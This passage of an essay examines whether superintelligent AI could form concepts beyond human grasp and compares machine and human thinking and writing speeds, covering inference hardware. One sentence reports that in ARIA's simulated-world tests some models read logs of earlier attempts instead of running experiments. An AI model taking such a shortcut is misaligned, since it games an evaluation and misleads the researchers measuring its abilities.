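Trazzi and Yampolskiy also advise against giving the machine more than ten gigabytes of storage. With more, they argue, it could store a copy of Wikipedia and be "qualitatively superintelligent" because it would have access to all human knowledge. People wrote Wikipedia, though no one person knows everything in it.

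### Explanations that are accurate or understandable, but not both

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it.

His example is a neural network that decides on mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete explanation would include all hundred facts and every weight in the network, which would amount to a copy of the network and help nobody. The bank could instead give the two facts that mattered most. But the other 98 contributed too, and with only those two the decision might have been different. So the customer can have either a complete explanation that they can't follow or a simple one that is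 inaccurate.

Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about data compression. He treats explanation as lossless compression, because a useful explanation must be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant. No lossless method can compress everything. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter string. The same holds at every length. He concludes that some decisions have no short, accurate explanation. An AI could restrict itself to decisions that do have one, but it would then sometimes miss the best decision.

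The theorem is correct, but it applies to strings in general, most of which are random. A trained network is far from random, because training shaped it to fit regularities in the world. The theorem shows that incompressible decisions are possible, but not that any real system makes them or that the best decisions are often among them.

Yampolskiy also treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that the network would have approved the loan if their income had been £4,000 higher and everything else had stayed the same. The bank can check this by running the network again with the higher income. The statement is short, accurate, and probably what the applicant most wanted to know, although it leaves out nearly everything about how the network works.

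He gives a similar example of a superintelligent chess program, which could justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A good player could follow this without knowing how the program found the sacrifice. People can often understand why a decision is right even when they can't understand the system that made it.

### Simplified explanations in ordinary science

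Yampolskiy says that incomprehensibility applies to science too, and scientific explanations do in a sense suffer from the same trade-off. A litre of air contains roughly 25 billion trillion molecules, and nobody can follow them all. Physicists instead use the law that, at a fixed volume, pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature. The law is slightly inaccurate for real gases and leaves out every individual molecule. A driver can still use it to predict that the pressure in a tyre will rise by about a tenth when the air inside warms from 10 to 40 degrees Celsius, and to explain why. This should count as understanding, since almost all human understanding is of this kind.

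The gas law works because the movements of individual molecules average out. The other 98 facts in the mortgage network may not. Simplification only partly works for human height. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect, so geneticists can explain in a sentence how height is inherited, but they cannot explain briefly and accurately why one particular man is 178 centimetres tall. Some of what AI systems learn is probably like this. A simplified explanation conveys understanding if it lets people predict new cases, which they have to test for each system separately.

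Such cases also may not show that machines have superhuman concepts. Yampolskiy quotes the writer David Weinberger, who thinks some machine models depend on so many particular interactions that people can't derive general principles from them. But there may be no general principles to derive. If so, the machine has an enormous number of details but no concept that people lack, because a concept has to be something another system could learn and reuse.

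Yampolskiy's three other arguments are weaker. One is that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 must be out of human reach, since nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ only ranks people against each other, so it doesn't measure which concepts a person could understand. A score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average, which on the usual bell curve means about one person in 10²³.

He also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given formal system. If decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But the machine would lack an explanation too, so this isn't evidence of a gap between machines and people.

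Finally, he compares people to simple automata that can't recognize patterns which more powerful automata can. A machine with only a few possible states can't check whether the brackets in a long formula match, because it can't keep count of them. Yampolskiy argues that a mind which holds seven items would be similarly limited next to one which holds a trillion. People can keep count on paper, however, and he concedes that with infinite time they would belong to the same class as the superintelligence.

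### Philosophical arguments for unthinkable thoughts

Yampolskiy gives a better case for a limit in principle by quoting the mathematician Richard Hamming. Hamming pointed out that dogs can smell odours and hear sounds that people can't, and asked why anyone should then be surprised by the remark "Perhaps there are thoughts we cannot think". Evolution may have left us unable to think in some directions, just as it left us unable to see ultraviolet light.

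Hamming's analogy between the senses and thought is weak because people cannot see ultraviolet light, yet they discovered it, measured its wavelength and explained why it causes sunburn. Limits on the senses have turned out to be poor guides to limits on thought. His remark is still reasonable as a warning against overconfidence, since he said only "perhaps".

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a specific example in his 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't reach that property, and he suggested that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. People know their own consciousness by introspection, but introspection reveals nothing about brain cells. Examining a brain reveals only cells and chemistry, and McGinn thought that reasoning from such observations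 would only ever lead to more physical properties. Neither method would then reach the property that connects the brain to consciousness, although it might be perfectly natural and another kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

The last step of McGinn's argument is the doubtful one. Physicists proposed curved spacetime because it explained what they saw, not because they had seen things that resembled it, and someone might find the basis of consciousness in the same way. Daniel Dennett objected instead that a monkey can't understand electrons but isn't puzzled by them either, because it can't understand the question. People do understand McGinn's question, or at least they argue about it at length. This doesn't prove they could understand the answer, but it makes the comparison with monkeys less convincing.

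Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people have the mental capacity to solve, from mysteries, which they don't. Children learn a language quickly from limited evidence, which he attributes to inborn structure. He argues that a structure that makes some things easy to learn should make others hard or impossible, just as the genes that give an embryo arms also prevent it from growing wings. His favourite example is that a rat can learn many mazes but never one where it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite similar reasoning from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think human intelligence consists largely of specialized instincts, like a spider's instinct for spinning webs.

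Human understanding very likely has limits, but nobody can reliably tell a problem beyond those limits from one that is merely unsolved. In 1790 Immanuel Kant wrote that it was absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws without design. Darwin published his theory of natural selection 69 years later. Unlike rats, scientists can also add to their innate abilities with notation, instruments and the work of earlier scientists.

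Jerry Fodor makes the most general argument, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argues that every mind must begin with some inborn means of forming concepts, which will allow some concepts and exclude others, so every mind is bounded, even one with no specialized parts. The main objection is that limited means can have unlimited reach. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, and a handful of basic instructions can make up any program. The physicist David Deutsch thinks human understanding has this kind of reach.

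Fodor's argument also applies to machines, since a network's design and training favour some concepts over others. For a machine to have concepts that people can't grasp, its limits would have to extend beyond ours somewhere, and Fodor gives no reason to think they would. Genewein and colleagues give a partial reason. They expect AI systems to face evolutionary pressures quite alien to those that shaped people, because AI systems can be copied, paused and restored. Minds that develop under such pressures might well form different concepts, though people might still be able to learn them.

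## Two arguments against machine concepts that people cannot grasp

Even if every mind has limits, as Fodor argued, people might still be able to grasp every concept a machine has. David Deutsch argues that they could, because people can understand anything that has an explanation. Some researchers at Google DeepMind raise another possibility, that an "abstraction barrier" may prevent machines that learn from human writing from forming any new concepts.

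### Deutsch's case that people can understand any explanation

Deutsch's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) starts from the fact that a machine with a small set of basic instructions and enough memory can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Early calculating machines, by contrast, each did one kind of job, such as adding or predicting tides. Once a computer has this general ability, improvements can only make it faster or give it more memory. A laptop can run a supercomputer's program, given enough time and storage. Deutsch thinks a computer could in principle simulate a brain, and by the Church–Turing thesis a person with pencil, paper and enough time can do whatever a computer does. So people and computers can do the same kinds of computation.

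Deutsch thinks people are special because, besides computing, they create explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. A good explanation, in his view, is hard to vary without spoiling it. His example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld, but the story would work just as well with another goddess who had another reason to bring winter. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. No part of this explanation can be replaced. It also implies that Australia has its winter in July, which the myth gets wrong.

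Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". If an explanation is too long to remember, a person can write it down, and if it involves too much calculation, a computer can do the tedious parts. In his view, the claim that a few truths would stay out of reach even with this help is no better than an appeal to the supernatural, because it places part of the world beyond explanation.

That last step doesn't follow, because something can be beyond a creature's understanding without being supernatural. A mortgage is beyond any dog's understanding, for example. Deutsch can answer that dogs don't create explanations at all, while people do, and that no higher ability exists, but his argument then depends on whether those claims are true.

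### Working out one token by hand

A language model offers an easy test of the claim that people can carry out any computation. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations for each token, which is about three quarters of a word, because it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A person who did one operation a second and never slept would need about 6,300 years to produce a single token. They would also need the parameters on paper, which would fill 200 million pages at 500 parameters to a page.

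The calculation is too long for one person, but sharing the work removes that limit. Eight billion people would have only 25 operations each, though passing the results around would take them far longer than the operations themselves. A computer does the whole calculation in a fraction of a second. No step is harder than arithmetic, so the example supports Deutsch's claim about computation.

Someone can follow every step of a program without understanding the result. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese uses a rule book to produce good answers to questions in Chinese. The person still understands none of it. Searle meant this to show that computers don't understand either, which people still dispute. A common reply is that the whole system, including the rule book, does understand Chinese. *Machines of Meaning*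 (2024) takes the position that some kinds of program can understand, and that the interesting question is which kinds and in what ways.

Both sides of that debate agree that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, and this is enough to challenge Deutsch's argument. If a person worked through a superintelligent program by hand, the program might likewise understand something that the person did not. So people's ability to carry out any computation doesn't show that they can understand everything.

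Deutsch's argument requires people to be able to explain the computation as well as perform it, and sometimes they can. Many children learn long division as a recipe and only later see why it works, because a teacher can explain it briefly. Good notation can also make an idea compact enough to grasp. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in twenty equations. Oliver Heaviside later used a new notation to rewrite them as four, which physics students now learn in a term. This is how people usually get past the limit on how much they can hold in mind at once, and Deutsch can reasonably expect it to keep working.

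But Deutsch has no proof that it always will. Mathematicians have proved that a universal computer can run any program that another computer can. Nobody has proved anything similar about explanations, and the theorem doesn't help, because the cheap laptop is universal too and can't create explanations just by being universal. Deutsch accepts this. He thinks people have a program that creates explanations and AI doesn't. He also has to assume that every such program can reach the same explanations, given enough time and memory. In favour of this conjecture, students have managed to learn every great theory so far. This record is one-sided, though, because it can't include explanations that nobody has been able to think of.

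Deutsch's argument therefore makes a limit in principle less likely but doesn't rule it out. It also implies that if explaining only requires the right program, a computer could create new concepts just as people do, and people could learn them. The argument for an abstraction barrier assumes the opposite, that computation alone can't produce new concepts, so the two arguments can't both be right. Both still count against concepts that only machines can grasp.

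### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues list the abstraction barrier among the possible obstacles to superintelligence, and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from text, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as forces, causes and prices. The models are extremely good at absorbing and recombining these concepts, but it is an open question whether they can go beyond them. If they can't, any superiority over people would come only from speed and memory. A single system might then level off near human ability, although a large group of such systems could still outperform any human organization. Yampolskiy would in that case be wrong about concepts, though Bostrom could still be right about speed and collective superintelligence.

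Lerchner's own argument is philosophical. A chip contains voltages, and somebody has to decide what they stand for. For example, a circuit with two inputs might output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the circuit computes "and", because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit computes "or", because the output is 1 whenever either input is 1. The circuit's physical properties don't determine which of the two it computes. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends Lerchner, says that computation always needs a "mapmaker" to decide which physical systems count as equivalent. Lerchner infers that computation can't discover new basic concepts unless an agent with experiences connects the symbols to the world.

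This reasoning is mainly about whether machines could be conscious, and it is less convincing about concepts. If the circuit controls the doors of a lift, they will close under the same conditions whether an engineer calls the circuit "and" or "or". *Machines of Meaning* reports a similar reply to Searle, that a program's effects on the machine that runs it give it at least a little meaning. Also, two machines could share a concept, in the sense used here, without either having experiences.

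The simpler point, that models inherit their concepts from people, does not depend on any of this. *Machines of Meaning* gives the example of Shakey, a robot built at the research institute SRI around 1970. Shakey had sensors and motors, and it made plans using a stored network of symbols. But programmers had worked out by hand what each symbol stood for, so the meanings were theirs. A language model picks up its concepts from text instead, but the people who wrote that text had already worked out what the words meant.

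Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual amount of text, all of it limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but a person would have failed too. A scholar who spent a lifetime in a library in 1650 would not have discovered general relativity. Getting from Newton's *Principia* to Einstein's theory took 228 years, many thousands of people, and a lot of equipment. The thought experiment suggests that reading isn't enough, but it gives no reason to think that machines with telescopes and laboratories would do worse than people with the same equipment.

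### The Einstein test

Genewein and colleagues use the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity to describe what current systems may be missing. Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as in a good analogy. Exploratory creativity means finding something new within existing rules, such as a new recipe in a known cuisine. Transformative creativity means creating a new way of thinking, such as quantum theory in physics or Cubism in painting. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI has so far worked mostly at the first two levels, even when it proves new theorems.

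It can be hard to say where exploration ends and transformation begins. One of Euclid's axioms implies that a line has exactly one parallel through any point outside it. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians dropped this axiom and arrived at new geometries, and Einstein later needed curved geometry for general relativity. A program could easily drop the axioms of any theory one by one, but it is difficult to recognize which of the resulting theories are worth keeping.

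Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for transformative creativity by asking whether an AI system could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. In a 2025 remark that Genewein and colleagues quote, he said the answer was clearly no. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a model only on knowledge from before 1911, according to the Chinese newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version, in which an AI system has to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs independently.

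A system that passed the test would have broken through the abstraction barrier, but it would not have shown that machines can have concepts that people cannot grasp, because thousands of physics students learn general relativity every year. The test can only establish whether machines form new concepts.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) explains why general relativity would be a hard case. Newton's theory fitted the evidence almost perfectly. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein started instead from the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, so that a person in a closed lift can't tell one from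 the other.

Zahavy calls this kind of leap abduction, which means inventing an explanation for a surprising fact, and argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. He concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's starting assumptions, and that it might notice the clash between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time.

"Structurally incapable" is too strong. Zahavy shows that prediction error alone would not have pushed a model towards relativity. But a trained model can still propose many unusual assumptions, and the question is whether it can pick out the good ones. Einstein also struggled with this. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but they rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity and lost two years.

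### Models that have read only old books

Several groups have tried something like Hassabis's test by training new models from scratch on old text. They can't simply tell a modern model to forget everything after 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. In tests for *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), some models also revealed their modern perspective by saying that they weren't familiar with something "as of 1914".

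Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of observations that had led physicists to new theories, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. As 张 reports, one of the model's answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. The model didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. It mainly imitated the style of old physics books.

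Talkie, by Nick Levine and colleagues, is one of the largest models of this kind, with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its makers avoided using modern AI tools to turn scanned pages into text, because such tools can add present-day facts to old documents. Some later knowledge got in anyway, and 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly.

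Leaks like this are hard to rule out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model's training text contains nothing from after its cut-off date, descriptions of later events should be harder for it to predict. They were harder on the whole for the historical models, but the difficulty rose gradually, starting shortly before the cut-off. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account that got into the training text by mistake.

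*Introducing talkie*, the announcement by the model's makers, reports a more encouraging result. They tested models trained on pre-1931 text on problems in Python, a programming language from 1991. They gave the models some example functions first and allowed 100 tries at each problem. In one problem, the models had a function that moves every letter of a message five places along the alphabet, and had to write another function to reverse it. A model solved this by changing a plus sign to a minus. It applied the idea of undoing an operation in a notation that didn't exist when its texts were written. But the concept was old, since ciphers of this kind go back to Julius Caesar.

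These results are weak evidence for a barrier. The historical models are small by today's standards, and a modern model of talkie's size would also do poorly at physics. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* treats it as an open question whether models trained only on old text can ever reason as well as modern ones. There may not be enough old text to find out. A success would also be hard to interpret, because a single leaked page about relativity could explain it.

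Other tests avoid old text. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and asks models to find the solutions, but a model might still recognize a famous idea. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, instead puts models in simulated worlds with hidden rules to discover. In early runs where old logs were visible, some models tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing experiments. Simulated worlds seem the most promising approach, because their designers can invent rules that no one has written about.

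### Learning from games and measurements

If the barrier comes from human text, machines might avoid it by learning from something else. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go through self-play, meaning it improved by playing against itself. It saw no human games, so any concepts it formed did not come from human players. People still chose the rules and defined winning, so this was exploration in Boden's sense, but a concept can be new or hard for people to grasp without being transformative. Genewein and colleagues also point to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks instead of one game.

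Programs can also learn from measurements. Zahavy cites AI Physicist, a system that rediscovered conservation laws from simulated trajectories. He also cites a method that extracts equations from data by looking for a formula with only a few terms. People usually supply the list of possible terms, so this kind of method still partly depends on human concepts.

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good concept either. Newton's achievement was to see that one law of gravity covers all solar systems. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model many simulated solar systems that obeyed this law. According to 张, the model did learn something from them, but it produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong.

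Mullainathan is more impressed by a result from May 2026, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He considers it a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions while solving the problem. The AI also combined many ideas already in the mathematical literature, and Mullainathan doesn't compare the result to Einstein's leap. But if he is right about the small abstractions, a system that learns from human writing can still form new concepts, though it remains an open question how far those can get from human ones.

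### Whether a mind with fewer limits would form fewer concepts

Fast communication might also keep machines from forming concepts beyond ours. Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication forces people to build abstractions. If he is right, a machine that communicates far faster might not need them.

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, quantifies the difference with an "embodiment factor", the speed at which a system computes divided by the speed at which it communicates. A desktop computer that performs 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second has a factor of 10. For a person, Lawrence uses about 100 bits a second for speech or reading and 10¹⁸ operations a second for simulating a brain, which gives a factor of 10¹⁶. The brain estimate is very uncertain, but with Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, the factor would still be 10¹².

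People can therefore share only a tiny fraction of what they think, whereas two computers could exchange files. In one of Lawrence's examples of how people cope, a woman who is losing her mother sits silently on the sofa. Her partner comes home and goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realizes that her partner knows. The sound carries almost no information, but she understands it because each of them has a detailed model of the other.

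Lawrence's examples are mostly about understanding other people, so they only partly support a general claim about abstraction. But he also makes a point that bears directly on concepts, which is that a program with enough data can predict what people will click on or buy without any model of their motives. For instance, it doesn't need the concept of jealousy to predict that someone will look at an ex-partner's photographs at midnight.

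*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) extends the idea to three limits. Human life is short, so people have to learn from few examples. A brain has a fixed amount of computing power, so people break problems into parts and set themselves subgoals. People also can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language and teaching. Machines are much less limited in all three ways, so Griffiths expects they may lack some of these traits.

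Griffiths's best example is the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used computers to show that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. Griffiths describes these shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table with little underlying structure. A complete table would need about 43 billion billion entries, so in practice programs search for solutions. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. These solvers memorize a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as finishing one side first. Their approach contains more concepts than the table does, and some of these also help with larger cubes, where a table for the ordinary cube would be useless.

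Although a mind without limits might have fewer concepts than people do, every machine has limits. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and a computer can easily store every answer. A machine that only multiplied three-digit numbers might never need to learn how multiplication works. For ten-digit numbers, the table would have nearly 10²⁰ entries, and learning the rule is far more efficient. Most interesting problems are more like the ten-digit case. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess. It could never search all the possible games, so it would have to rely on approximations.

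A machine with more memory than a person can go longer without forming concepts, but it will need them too on a hard enough problem. Its concepts may differ from ours because it doesn't have to divide an idea into pieces small enough for human working memory. People trying to learn such a concept would find it too large to hold in mind at once. Deutsch would expect them to find a way to break it into smaller parts, as Heaviside's notation did for Maxwell's theory. This will often work, but the shortest solutions to the Rubik's cube show that the parts of a correct answer don't always make sense on their own.

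## How much faster machines think

Bostrom compares components and puts a microprocessor at ten million times the speed of a neuron. Yet the leading language models of late 2026 write only about fifteen times as fast as a person speaks. The gap comes mostly from the time a chip spends fetching a model's parameters from memory, so it reflects present engineering more than any limit on digital minds.

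### The hundred-step limit

Each neuron in a chain needs about five milliseconds, so a chain that finishes in half a second can have only about a hundred neurons. If a driver brakes half a second after a child runs into the road, the chain must be even shorter, because the foot also takes time to move.

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this limit to test theories of the mind. People recognize a face or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds, so a theory that requires thousands of sequential steps for either task can't be right. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom says that anything the brain does in under a second can involve not much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen.

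The limit applies to the length of the chain, and each link can consist of millions of neurons working at once. The count is also rough, since the brain has no central clock. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that brain activity has several rhythms at once, from about 5 to 80 cycles a second. Longer tasks allow more links. A minute of mental arithmetic allows 12,000, though the person doing it may notice only thirty or so steps, such as carrying a digit.

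A language model has a similar limit for each token. Its layers run in order, and a large model has about a hundred of them (GPT-3, from 2020, had 96). So a model picks each token in roughly as many stages as a brain has for a snap judgment, though counting the successive operations within each layer would give several hundred. To do more steps, the model has to write a token and start again from the first layer. Over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, it runs about a million layer steps in sequence.

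A signal would take 83 minutes to pass through a chain of a million neurons at five milliseconds each. A language model writing 80 tokens a second passes through a million layers in about two minutes, which makes a layer 40 times as fast as a neuron. A two-gigahertz processor completes 250,000 clock cycles while the model works through one layer, which accounts for the rest of the ten-million-fold difference in speed between a clock cycle and a neuron.

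### How fast people take in and give out information

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their main example is typing. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this means the typist might produce any of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down drastically when they have to type random letters.

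The low figure is not mainly due to slow fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Identifying which of 43 billion billion arrangements the cube is in takes 65 bits. In one world-record solve, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a perception rate of nearly 12 bits a second, and then solved it in about 7 seconds. If hands were much slower than minds, competitors would spend far longer turning the cube than studying it.

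Other tasks give somewhat different rates. The record holder for memorizing a shuffled pack of cards managed about 18 bits a second, and the record holder for memorizing binary digits about 5. Reading gives 28 to 45. Zheng and Meister's table lists 13 bits a second for listening to English but 39 for speech in 17 languages, mainly because the 17-language study estimated how predictable each syllable was from only the one before it. People use much more context, which makes each syllable easier to predict and lowers the rate. The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate.

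The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. Each of the eye's six million or so cone cells, which detect colour, can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion. The optic nerve can carry only about 100 million bits a second, since each of its roughly one million fibres can fire around 50 times a second at two bits a spike. Using round figures of a billion bits a second for the senses and 10 for behaviour, Zheng and Meister calculate a ratio of 100 million, which they call possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science. The billion is an upper limit, because neighbouring cones usually receive almost the same light and so transmit much of the same information.

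Many people find the low figure hard to believe because they seem to see a whole scene in detail at a glance. Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner party guests to close their eyes and describe what is in front of them.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a better objection. He told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had ignored the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including those would give a much higher rate, though Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The brain-implant company Paradromics estimates that describing a person's posture alone would take about 465 bits a second. Paradromics develops high-bandwidth implants, so it has a reason to prefer large numbers, but controlling the body while walking over rough ground surely takes more than 10 bits a second.

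The figure also leaves out thinking that doesn't show in the result. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), it measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed doesn't. A chess player who thinks for five minutes and then chooses one of 32 legal moves produces at most five bits, or one bit a minute, even though the choice may have taken an enormous amount of computation.

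Still, it allows a fair comparison between people and machines when both do the same task. A language model that writes 60 tokens a second produces about 45 words, or 225 characters, in that time. At one bit a character, that is 225 bits a second, about twenty times the typist's rate.

People also seem unable to do several demanding things at once. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although following a hundred lines of play in parallel would be a great advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that this limit comes from early nervous systems, which steered animals towards food and needed to choose only one path because an animal can only be in one place. If abstract thought reuses this machinery, it may have kept the same limit. A chess program, by contrast, can examine different moves on different processors at the same time.

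Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly because he thinks people type too slowly to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second through an implant, and could use a telephone instead. The implants they review are slower. One turns imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, and another decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. Those speeds are very useful for a paralysed person who can't speak. But if Zheng and Meister are right that the limit lies in the brain, better implants would not bring people close to machine speed.

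### Why a fast chip writes slowly

Speech at 160 words a minute, the rate guidelines recommend for narrating a presentation, is about 3.6 tokens a second. Expert typing is about 2.7, and silent reading, at a typical 240 words a minute, is about 5.3. A chip running a large model is far from many thousands of times faster than these rates, even though it does quadrillions of operations a second.

A large model's parameters don't fit beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, so they sit in separate memory chips, and the processor has to fetch them again for every token. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from its memory. At that speed, reading a model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 80 tokens a second, about 22 times the rate of speech.

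Generating one token takes about 200 billion arithmetic operations. The B200 can do about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so it can finish these in less than a twentieth of a millisecond. Its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time, so doubling their clock rate would make almost no difference to how fast the model generates text.

Operators use the idle circuits to serve many customers at once. After the processor has fetched a parameter, it can apply that parameter to a hundred conversations almost as quickly as to one. The chip then generates about 8,000 tokens a second in total, but each customer still gets only 80.

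A model can read faster than it writes because all the words of a document are available from the start, so it can process thousands of them each time it fetches its parameters. On one chip, a model of this size would need nearly half an hour to write a 100,000-word novel but could read one in well under a minute, if its context window were large enough. A person takes about seven hours to read a novel of that length, so the model reads several hundred times as fast, a much bigger lead than it has in writing.

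A smaller model writes faster because it has fewer parameters to fetch. With 8 billion parameters instead of 100 billion, the same calculation gives 1,000 tokens a second. Many of today's large models get part of this benefit by using only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters might use only 50 billion per token, and could in principle write at 160 tokens a second on hardware like this.

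Adding chips also helps, though less and less. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the 100-billion-parameter model, they can read it in about 1.6 milliseconds. But they also have to exchange results, typically twice per layer. With a hundred layers and ten microseconds per exchange, that adds 2 milliseconds to every token, so the speed rises to about 280 tokens a second instead of 640. It can never pass 500, however many chips the operator adds. In practice there are further delays. The vLLM project, which makes open-source software for running language models, split the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 eight ways and got 163 tokens a second when serving one request at a time.

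Another method is to guess ahead. A small, fast model proposes, for example, the next five tokens, and the large model checks all five in parallel, as it does with input text. If the first three are right, the large model has gained at least three tokens from one reading of its parameters. This works best on predictable text, such as the routine parts of a computer program. Diffusion models start with a rough version of a whole passage and improve many tokens at each pass, instead of writing from left to right.

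Special hardware reduces the problem by keeping the parameters closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate with a large amount of fast memory built in. *Fastest AI in 2026*, a software company's guide, cites measurements by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, in which Cerebras ran the model Llama 4 Scout at 2,600 tokens a second. That was 19 times as fast as the fastest cloud provider using GPUs, which are more general-purpose chips such as the B200.

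The startup Taalas builds a model's parameters into a chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) lists the Taalas chip at 17,000 tokens a second. The chip can run only one model, a heavily compressed version of the small and fairly old Llama 3.1 8B.

Running a model faster also costs more. In February 2026 Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. The programmer Simon Willison worked out that, for long inputs, it would cost customers $225 per million output tokens, six times the usual $37.50. The price is probably higher because a chip has to serve fewer customers at once to serve each of them faster.

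### Speeds measured in late 2026

Independent measurements of the leading models agree fairly well with the calculation for a single chip. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's September 2026 model writes 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports 45 to 49 for OpenAI's model of the same month, and another Artificial Analysis measurement put that model's fastest setting at 54. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and has a fast mode that would raise its speed to about 130.

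The fastest models are much smaller or work differently. Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 are the fastest in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models. Artificial Analysis' *Celeris* lists Celeris-1 at 1,538 tokens a second, but LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* lists it at only 743. The two sites may treat the wait before the first token differently, which matters a lot when the whole answer takes a second. Early in 2026, the fastest model on Artificial Analysis' list was Mercury 2, a diffusion model, at 809 tokens a second.

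| Activity or system | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech |
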